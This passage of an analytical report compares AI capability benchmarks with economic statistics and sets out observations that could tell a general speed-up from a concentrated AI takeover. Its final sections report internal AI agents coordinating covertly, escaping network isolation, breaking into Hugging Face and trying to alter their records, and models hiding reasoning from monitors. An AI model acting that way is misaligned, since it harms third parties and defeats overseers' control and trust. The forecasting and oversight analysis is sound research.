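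According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. So 14 points a year is about 70% of the distance between those two models. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points, so a difference of a point or two between scores from different versions means very little.

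METR's time horizons have grown even faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But the longest values are very uncertain. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to measure its limits. A METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy".

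METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still much weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

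Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, part of the gap between AI progress and economic growth comes from measuring AI on unusually tidy tasks.

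US output figures are noisy too. Annualised growth rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 2.2% for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.4% for the third. A month later the bureau raised its third-quarter estimate to 4.3% (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*). RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) attributes the change mainly to higher figures for investment and consumer spending. Some of that investment is spending on AI data centres, which adds to output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

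| Measure | Latest reading | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 166 | Rising by 14 points a year |
| METR time horizon | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 3 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| US output, annualised growth | 4.3% (third quarter of 2026) | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| US output per hour worked, growth over a year | 2.1% (to the third quarter of 2026) | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
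| US businesses using AI | 24.6% (early October 2026) | 17.3% in November 2025 |

The five quarterly growth rates above have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If quarters are independent and AI adds 1 point to annual growth, the effect would take about four years of data to reach twice its standard error. An extra 5 points would be noticeable within a quarter or two. GDP data can therefore rule out a growth explosion this year, but they can't yet show whether AI is adding something like the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel calculated.

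Productivity figures remove some of the noise by dividing output by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The improvement is real but hard to credit to AI, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019.

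### How many firms use AI

The figures on businesses come from a US Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share that did rising from 17.3% to 24.6% in just under a year. At that pace, the share would reach half of all firms in about three more years.

AI use is more common among larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, up from about 30% in February. A year earlier, the figure was about 12%. In November 2025, however, the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Much of the apparent tripling over the year came from this change, so the figures before and after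 it aren't directly comparable. The wording changed again in October 2026, after a presidential order, and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI".

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share of businesses that paid for an AI product was more than half by September 2026, over twice the Census figure. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers may adopt new software earlier than other firms.

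None of these figures measures the automation share, f. A shop that used a chatbot once to write a sign counts the same as a company that runs its customer service on AI. If every firm in the country bought one subscription, adoption would reach 100%, but f would barely change.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Individual statistics are noisy, so economists have looked for a combination that would show a growth explosion approaching. In 2021 William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, asked whether advances in computing and AI were close to a threshold beyond which growth would keep accelerating. He called this an economic singularity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs he proposed:

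1. Firms can easily substitute capital for labour, meaning that σ between the two is above 1.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The capital stock is growing faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Computers, software and similar equipment make up a rising share of capital.
6. Productivity gains that official accounts leave out are getting bigger.

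Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The lab's Takeoff Tracker repeats the exercise every month, but it keeps only the second, third and fifth signs.

The lab dropped the first because estimates of σ are hard to keep current and to interpret. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are well below 1, which would count against a singularity. But they describe past technology, and σ might already have changed by the time economists had enough data to notice.

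The fourth sign, the ratio of capital to output, could rise or fall. Companies might build huge numbers of chips before AI can do enough work to pay for them, which would raise the ratio. Once machines did nearly everything, though, better technology would let each machine produce more, and the ratio would fall. Suppose $4 of capital produces $1 of output a year. If technology then doubles what every machine can make, the same capital produces $2, and the ratio drops from 4 to 2 during a boom.

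The sixth sign is hard to track because nobody publishes regular figures for gains that official statistics leave out. The lab plans to add it using GDP-B, its project to measure benefits that GDP doesn't count.

### The Takeoff Tracker's readings

The tracker has 12 indicators. In June 2026 the lab classified them as follows.

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
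| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; the ten-year real interest rate; capital's share of spending through the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest industry |
| Contradictory | None |

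The supply-chain measures estimate how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital across all stages of production. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a circuit board. The manufacturer spends $60 on components and $25 on wages, and keeps $15 for the owners of its factory. If $40 of the money for components goes to owners of capital further up the chain, capital's share is 55%. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without paid labour, which is required for the economic feedback loop to run at full strength. The share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling.

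To classify an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend line to the indicator's history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the values tend to stray from the line and for how long. It then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019, which fluctuate as much as the real values used to, but around the level the trend line had reached in 2010. The lab then compares the average of the past year's data with these simulations. An average in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, the next 15% as mild, the bottom 20% as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

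The choice of 2010 matters a great deal. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that trend. The top 5% then begins about 3.3 points above the 2010 level. If the indicator kept rising at the same rate, it would reach that threshold in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Both of the strong readings seem to reflect long-running trends. In its notes, the lab describes each as continuing its historical upward trend, and it deliberately counts that persistence as evidence in itself. This is reasonable if takeoff is the end of a long process of automation. But it means "strong evidence" refers to how far the indicator has moved since 2010, not to any recent acceleration.

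In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income was already rising long before modern AI, while growth stayed near 2% a year. The Tribune reports that labour's share fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so capital's share has probably risen further since June. Automation could explain this, but so could companies with little competition charging higher prices.

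Even if nothing had changed since 2010, some positive readings would be likely by chance. Each of the 12 indicators would have a 5% chance of a strong reading and a 15% chance of a mild one, for an average of 0.6 strong readings and 1.8 mild ones. The actual counts were 2 and 3. This difference is weaker evidence of change than it looks, because three of the five positive readings concern computers, software or research and tend to move together.

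The recent jump in GDP growth probably won't change the output reading much, because the lab averages growth over a year. Replacing one quarter's 2.2% growth with 4.3% raises the average by only about half a percentage point. The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff so far. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, says there is still little sign of a rapid wave of automation in the economic data.

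### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of the tracker's indicators measure what has already happened. The real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) also reflects what people expect.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They will lend money only if they get a lot more back. Economists often write this as

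real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer things sooner, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a percentage point to the real interest rate. A confident forecast of 20% annual growth would then push real rates above 20%.

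The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2025) set out this argument formally and support it with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth tends to go with higher long-term real interest rates. The relationship is plausible, but those countries had ordinary growth rates, so applying it to an economy that doubles every few years is a large extrapolation.

In June, the Stanford lab judged the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds to be high but within its historical range. This suggests that investors as a group don't confidently expect explosive growth in the next ten years.

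It says much less about whether they think explosive growth is possible. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that their incomes will grow by 20% a year for the next decade and a 90% chance of 2%. In the first case they would be about 6.2 times richer in ten years, and in the second about 1.2 times. With γ at 1, a dollar repaid in ten years is worth

0.9/1.22 + 0.1/6.19 ≈ 0.75

of a dollar today. Ignoring impatience, investors would want about $1.33 back for each dollar they lend, compared with $1.22 if they were certain of 2% growth. That raises the yearly interest rate by only 0.9 points, which many other things could do. If they thought the chance was 50%, the rate would rise by about 5.4 points and be very hard to miss.

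Interest rates could also rise even if people did not expect faster growth. Companies that borrow to build data centres and governments with large deficits compete with other borrowers for money, which can push rates up. A rise also would not show whether people expected a boom or a disaster, because someone who thinks AI will kill everyone in 2035 has no more reason to save for 2040 than someone who expects to be rich by then.

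Interest rates could also stay low even if explosive growth were likely. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, and the owners of AI companies, who would gain the most, may be too few to offset this. People may also save more if they think owning shares will be the only way to earn an income after AI automates their work. Investors may also be wrong, and the people who know most about AI may not have enough money to move the bond market, or may prefer to buy shares in chip companies.

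### When half the basket becomes nearly free

Even if AI transforms production, measured growth depends on how statisticians add up goods whose prices have changed by very different amounts. This is a problem for Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which relies on world output.

Suppose people spend $50 of every $100 on goods that AI can make much more cheaply, such as software and films, and $50 on things it barely affects, such as land and childcare. If the first group becomes 10 times cheaper, the same purchases cost $55, so $100 buys 1.82 times as much as before. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, they cost just over $50, and $100 buys almost twice as much as before.

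| | First half 10 times cheaper | First half 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original basket | $55 | $50.005 |
| Growth in output, buying in the same proportions | 1.82-fold | 2.00-fold |
| Yearly growth if this takes ten years | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Growth in output, always spending half on each | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |

In the second row, a thousandfold difference in technology changes total output by only 10%. Weak links in production have the same effect, but here the limit comes from what people want to buy. If people kept spending half their money on films when they could get 10,000 times as many, output would rise 100-fold, as in the last row. The result again depends on σ, this time between the goods people consume.

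The statistic in the second row is correct, because people who want films and childcare in fixed proportions are only about twice as well off. But a forecaster who estimated AI's capabilities from output couldn't tell the two columns apart, even though the second might involve far more capable and dangerous systems.

### The choice of price year

Statisticians also have to decide which year's prices to use. A simplified economy might produce 50 computers and 50 haircuts, each selling for $1. Decades later, it might produce 5,000 computers at a cent each and 60 haircuts, still at $1 each.

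At the old prices, output has risen from $100 to $5,060, or about 51-fold. At the new prices, the same change in quantities raises output from $50.50 to $110, or about 2.2-fold.

US statisticians calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring periods at both periods' prices, average the two results and multiply these averages together, so they don't have to choose a single year's prices. If computers made up roughly half of spending throughout, this method would give about tenfold growth.

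In effect, this applies the cost-share rule to everything people buy, so a product that becomes extremely cheap usually loses weight in the total, leaving the total weighted toward things that have improved slowly. If AI did nearly everything for free but couldn't produce another house on the same street or another painting by Vermeer, houses and old paintings would make up a growing share of GDP.

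US growth may have looked steady through electrification, cars and computers partly because the goods that improved most abruptly soon carried little weight in the growth figures. This weakens the common argument that AI must arrive gradually because past growth was steady. The long record does show that people kept getting better at producing the goods that no invention transformed, but not that the inventions themselves progressed smoothly.

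Using old prices throughout would create the opposite problem. Suppose somebody finds a way to make gold as cheaply as steel, and builders start using it for water pipes. People would have much the same plumbing as before, but if gold used to cost $100 million a tonne, a million tonnes of pipe would count as $100 trillion of output, almost as much as the whole world now produces in a year.

Economists could instead add up the most that people would pay for everything they use. This would give the first few computers a high value and the five-thousandth a low one, which is closer to their real benefit. It still wouldn't measure AI progress, because an AI system that could take over a government might never have given consumers anything they would pay for.

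### New goods and free services

Price indices compare an item's current price with its earlier price, so they can miss the gain from products that nobody could buy before. Suppose a family would have paid $500 for round-the-clock tutoring by an AI system, and a company launches it at $100. The family gains $400 in value beyond what it pays, but standard statistics record only the $100 and later price changes. Nordhaus made a similar point in the 1990s, arguing that conventional price indices had missed most of the fall in the cost of light because they treated each new kind of lamp as a separate product.

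New AI models raise this problem every few months. Anthropic charges less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for the previous version, and the new model produces text up to 30% faster. Statisticians can measure both changes, but it is much harder to value the new model's ability to complete software projects that Anthropic's engineers say were otherwise infeasible. If statisticians count only the lower price, they will underestimate how much more customers get for their money.

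Free services can even reduce measured output. If 100 million people each stop paying an accountant $200 and use a free AI system to do their taxes, GDP falls by $20 billion. They still get their taxes done, and they keep the $200. If they spend it on something else and the accountants find other work, GDP recovers, but it still leaves out the free tax help. The GDP-B project tries to measure the value of free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give one up.

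These omissions could hide a modest speed-up, but probably not an explosive one. For true US growth to be 10% a year while the official figure was 2.5%, statisticians would have to miss new benefits worth 7.5% of GDP, which is about $2.3 trillion, or $6,800 per person. They would also have to miss at least that much in further new benefits every year. Free chatbots seem unlikely to provide this much. Hiding one extra percentage point of growth would require missing benefits worth about $900 per person, which is more plausible.

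Energy use provides a rough check, because statisticians can count it in kilowatt-hours without choosing which year's prices to use. An economy with far more factories and robots would probably use much more energy, even if nobody knew how to value what they made. In June the tracker's reading was neutral for total energy use and only mild for electricity.

### Changes that GDP doesn't show

GDP data can show no change even when part of the economy has changed. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* led to an exchange about typists. Computers largely took over their work without any visible effect on GDP growth in the 1990s, but a count of people employed as typists would have shown the change clearly.

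Many firms could replace employees with AI at the same time while growth stayed near 2%, because a firm that does so may produce no more than before. Employment by occupation and labour's share of income would change, and neither measure depends on the choice of price index.

Some AI progress doesn't show up in economic statistics because it hasn't affected the wider economy yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that an 11-week METR investigation found Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The systems responsible included internal models that Anthropic hadn't released, so other firms couldn't have used them to produce anything. Better price indices wouldn't capture this progress, because the economy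 outside the company hadn't changed yet.

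## Observations that would tell a general speed-up from a concentrated takeover

Forecasters need more than economic statistics to find out what is happening inside AI companies. The most useful observations are those for which the main views predict different results. The table gives each view's rough prediction for six things forecasters could watch. "Slow following" is the view that AI advances fast while the economy follows slowly.

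| Observation | General speed-up | Slow following | Concentrated takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth across industries | Faster in most industries | Close to normal in most industries | Often normal until late |
| Lead of the best AI developer | Short, because rivals copy it | Short or long | Long, or growing |
| Gap between internal and released systems | Short, because companies sell what they have | Usually short | Widening |
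| Use of computing power | Mostly for customers | Follows customers' demand | Moves to internal research even when customers want more |
| Research speeding up inside one laboratory | Sales rise with it | Sales of the new systems rise slowly | The best systems are not for sale |
| Political or military influence | Grows with revenue | Changes little | Grows well before revenue |

Because a general speed-up can still end in concentration, a reading that fits one today doesn't rule out a takeover later.

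### Growth across industries

Government statisticians publish output by industry, so forecasters can compare growth in the whole economy with growth in the median industry. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size and grows by 5%. Every industry might have grown by 5%, or one might have grown by 32% and the other nine by 2%. Median growth is 5% in the first case and 2% in the second.

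A boom in data centres can make growth look broader than it is. Builders, power companies and equipment makers all sell more, even if AI hasn't made any of them more productive. A better test would be output per hour worked in industries that don't supply AI companies. For the US economy as a whole, neither productivity nor the Takeoff Tracker shows a decisive change so far. That is some evidence that a general speed-up hasn't already begun, but it fits both of the other views.

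### The lead of the best developer

A company is more likely to gain decisive power if its rivals can't catch up quickly. Epoch AI measures how long each model stays at the top of its capability index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

Counting models can make competition between companies look closer than it is, because a company can replace its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for over six months. Epoch's scores also seem to put OpenAI first from December 2025 until at least June 2026, through several new models. But by June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind, which is about a week of progress at 14 points a year and far less than the uncertainty in either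 score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a rival index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, while Epoch's index put OpenAI ahead, so the lead was probably small.

If AI progress accelerates, a lead that stays the same in weeks grows in points on Epoch's index, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that after full automation of AI research, and without other bottlenecks, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months. Seven weeks of progress now adds about 2 points. At ten times the pace it would add 19, almost the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Forecasters should therefore track leads in both weeks and points.

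### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show how quickly AI's abilities spread beyond the companies that developed them first. Epoch AI finds that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points.

The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it does better in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, which is closer to the stricter figure. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't practise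 on.

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is especially relevant to a takeover. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. It compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, with closed models from the previous November and February. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months in October for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

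If the leader is a country instead of a company, the relevant gap is longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as 14.

All these gaps are short compared with the decades that factories took to adopt electricity. Such short gaps make it harder for any company to gain decisive power from a system it has released. They are much less useful for telling whether the whole economy is speeding up or following AI slowly, because many companies can have excellent AI while most of the economy is still learning to use it.

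### Systems that developers keep to themselves

A public index can't show a lead that a developer keeps secret. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives no score for it or for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose open models trail the best released models by four months, and a company has been using a better system internally for six months. Open models are then ten months behind the company's system, but the index shows a gap of only four.

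Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her Axios report draws on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. The sources say that researchers have struggled to control these models in internal tests, and that people at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing their best models. Some outsiders have seen what the models can do but cannot use them. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from an unreleased version of Claude.

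The sources' phrase "far more powerful" is too vague for a forecaster to plot. A better measure would be the time between a company first having a system at a given level and releasing one that good. If a company reaches a level in January and releases a system at that level in May, the gap is four months. If it reaches the next level the following January but doesn't release a system at that level until December, the gap has grown to eleven months.

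OpenAI took a step towards such a measure in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text after their initial training. The score, log-perplexity, is

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the typical probability these models gave to the correct token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

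These scores can show progress before release, but not yet which laboratory is ahead. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code, and other laboratories haven't published comparable figures. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a system with longer tokens would get a worse score for the same ability. Scoring per character would fix that, but would still miss improvements from later training, which teaches models to reason at length.

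Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes someone at METR who says that tracking it is better than tracking computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

### Safety or hoarding

Even with a perfect measure of the internal gap, outsiders wouldn't know why a company was holding a system back. Epoch AI says that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". A company might fear what its system would do, be unable to run it cheaply enough for customers, or want to keep an advantage that rivals could copy after a release.

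How much the company lets its own staff and researchers use the system is more informative. A company worried about safety should restrict internal use too, while one that wants to exploit a secret advantage should use the system as much as it can. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted the first point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic said it had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

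OpenAI's behaviour in September also offers some evidence. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network isolation. Such a pause delays a company's research, so it is better evidence of concern for safety than a delayed release. But it lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI could have had both motives.

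Independent testing would help more. If a company says in advance what would allow it to release a withheld system, outside evaluators with access to the system can check whether the company keeps its word. A company that kept changing its requirements for release or refused outside testing would look more like it was hoarding the system.

Withholding a dangerous model for safety can make a concentrated takeover easier, even when nobody intends one. If a company withholds a model for two years, its staff will have had two years' exclusive use of it, and a later chief executive or government might be less careful.

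### Computing power and research inside one laboratory

An AI company has to divide its chips between customers and its own research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Moving chips from customers to research would then have an effect similar to hiring a very large number of researchers at once.

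Companies don't publish a full breakdown of how they use their chips, but outsiders could roughly estimate it from capacity and sales. Suppose a company's chips could provide $40 billion of AI services a year at current prices, and the company sells $20 billion. Then at most half of its computing power serves paying customers. If capacity triples while sales only double, that limit falls to a third.

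A fall in the share of a company's chips that serves paying customers could be a sign of a takeover, but customers may not want any more AI services. Prices and waiting lists would help distinguish these explanations. If the company turns away customers who would pay well, it must think its own use of the chips is worth more than the lost revenue. If it cuts prices and still has spare chips, adoption is probably slow. Free users and preparations for a large training run can also lower the share for a few months, so a single reading would be weak evidence.

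Forecasters could apply a similar test when a company's research speeds up but its sales don't. Suppose its best internal system gains 15 points in a year while its revenue barely grows. If its released system also gained 15 points, customers have the better AI but haven't found much use for it, as expected if the economy is slow to follow AI progress. If the released system gained only 3 points, the company is keeping most of the improvement to itself.

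The 2026 evidence shows faster research but not weak sales. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's prediction scores improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. If press reports are right, both companies' revenue has grown several-fold. Neither company appears to be abandoning its customers, but revenue from earlier systems could keep growing for a while after a company stopped selling its best ones.

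Anthropic publishes the share of its research led by AI, which is the most direct public figure on automation but doesn't show how the company uses its chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that companies also report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Those figures would help outsiders estimate how much more a company could speed up its research by moving chips from serving customers to research.

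### Influence out of proportion to revenue

Large companies usually have political influence, so forecasters could compare AI companies with companies of similar size in other industries on lobbying, government contracts and the number of officials who rely on each company's advice. They would also want to know which officials can use a company's AI before the public can. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. It adds that automating important government work could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize power.

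This is the hardest sign to measure, because the most important influence may be private. If a minister regularly takes advice from an AI system, that won't appear in any table of contracts. Defence ministries also buy AI for ordinary office work, so a large contract may not be evidence of military power.

Some AI abilities are already worth far more strategically than they cost. When developers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. These attacks could be very valuable to an intelligence agency, but $6,000 of computing has no visible effect on GDP. Because GLM-5.3 is an open model, the example also shows that a dangerous ability can be cheap and have little effect on output without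 being concentrated in one company.

### A worked example of updating

Some observations should change a forecast much more than others. Suppose someone gives a general speed-up a 30% chance, slow following 50% and a concentrated takeover 20%. The next table shows how likely each observation would be over the next two years if each view were right. These percentages and the numbers in the table are invented.

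| Observation | General speed-up | Slow following | Concentrated takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth stays normal | 40% | 95% | 85% |
| The internal gap widens greatly, if companies rarely withhold systems for safety | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| The internal gap widens greatly, if they often do | 30% | 40% | 60% |

To update, the forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each view by the chance of the observation under that view, then divides by the total. If growth stays normal, the calculation is

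- general speed-up: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120
- slow following: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475
- concentrated takeover: 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.170

The total is 0.765, so the chance of a general speed-up falls to 0.120/0.765, or about 16%, roughly half what it was before the two years of normal growth. The chance of slow following rises to 62% and that of a takeover to 22%. The observation barely helps to distinguish these two, since slow following was 2.5 times as likely as a takeover before it and is 2.8 times as likely after it.

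If the gap between internal and released systems also widens greatly, the forecaster multiplies 0.120, 0.475 and 0.170 by the chances in the second or third row, then divides each product by their sum.

| What the forecaster has seen | General speed-up | Slow following | Concentrated takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Normal growth | 16% | 62% | 22% |
| Normal growth and a wider gap, if withholding for safety is rare | 6% | 38% | 55% |
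| Normal growth and a wider gap, if withholding for safety is common | 11% | 58% | 31% |

A wider gap makes the takeover view the most likely one if companies rarely withhold systems for safety, but raises its probability only from 22% to 31% if they often do. Evidence about why companies withhold systems is therefore almost as useful as evidence about the gap itself.

Suppose the company in the last case also sharply limits its own use of the withheld system. If that is three times as likely under the other two views as under the takeover view, the chance of a takeover falls to about 13%, lower than where it started.

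The calculation treats the observations as independent under each view, which probably overstates their combined strength as evidence. If companies keep their best systems to themselves, output is less likely to accelerate, so normal growth and a wider gap tend to occur together. The calculation also assumes that only one of the views can be right. A forecaster who expects a general speed-up to end in a takeover would need to add that as a fourth possibility.

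### Which signs come early enough to act on

Growth across industries is the last of the six signs to appear, because industries must first adopt AI and official statistics must then be published. The first estimate of quarterly US output appears about four months after the quarter begins. If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, it would advance more in those four months than it would in three years at today's pace.

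A developer's lead on a public index is visible much sooner, usually within weeks of a release. It is an early sign only if companies sell their best systems; otherwise it is late or misleading.

The earliest signs are changes in the internal gap, the use of computing power and the speed of research inside a laboratory, which could all appear before anyone outside feels the effects. They are also the hardest signs for the public to see. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing. It suggests that governments require standard reports or place independent auditors inside companies. Annual reports would be too slow during a rapid acceleration, but monthly figures could give some warning.

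Outsiders might notice political influence early or late. A company might spend years becoming indispensable to a government, which would give them many chances to notice. An AI system might instead win over a few officials in a week, and outsiders might learn of it only from the decisions that followed.

An early sign also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a widening internal gap gives twelve months' warning, but a new law takes eighteen months to pass and enforce. A new law would come too late, but the warning could trigger one that already exists. Pachocki proposes something similar for AI companies, which would agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measures, and not go beyond them until they can monitor their systems better. An early reading would then be useful because the companies would already have agreed how to respond.

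### A takeover without economic warning

The hardest case is a takeover in which output, employment and sales all look normal until it is too late to respond. Kokotajlo describes several ways this could happen in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. One relies on the idea that it is easier to cause harm than to create wealth. He argues that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, though none could make the world economy grow faster. An AI system or its owner might therefore be able to threaten everyone long before either could raise output.

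Economic data can't test for a concentrated takeover in time, so people who argue that one could happen need to accept other evidence. Of Kokotajlo's five conditions for a slow takeoff, the easiest to check in 2026 are the number of leading projects and whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones. Several companies score close together on public indices, which counts against a takeover by one project far ahead of the rest, at least if their unreleased systems are also close.

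At least one serious smaller failure has also occurred. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident had no visible effect on output. It makes it harder to argue that a dangerous loss of control would come without any warning, or to dismiss loss of control as a theoretical worry.

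A system that could hide all its plans, as in Yudkowsky's example, might give no such warning, and tests of its abilities might also be misleading. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a harmless explanation for the people monitoring them. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing AI to get worse as models become more aware of being tested.

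Log-perplexity may be harder for a system to fake, because developers measure it before they train the model to pursue tasks. But it shows only that a model is becoming more capable, not what the model can do or would try to do. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next.

If some takeovers would produce no warning signs, the absence of signs can lower the estimated risk only so far. Suppose the 20% chance of a takeover consists of 15% for one that would probably produce warning signs and 5% for a silent one. Over the next two years, the first kind has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm. In every other case, including a silent takeover, there is a 20% chance of a false alarm. If no alarm sounds, the chance of a takeover with warning signs falls from 15% to about 4%, but the chance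 of a silent one rises from 5% to 5.6%. Only precautions that don't wait for a sign can reduce that remaining risk, such as OpenAI's new requirement, reported by unwire.hk, that developers isolate the training of its most advanced models from the internet.
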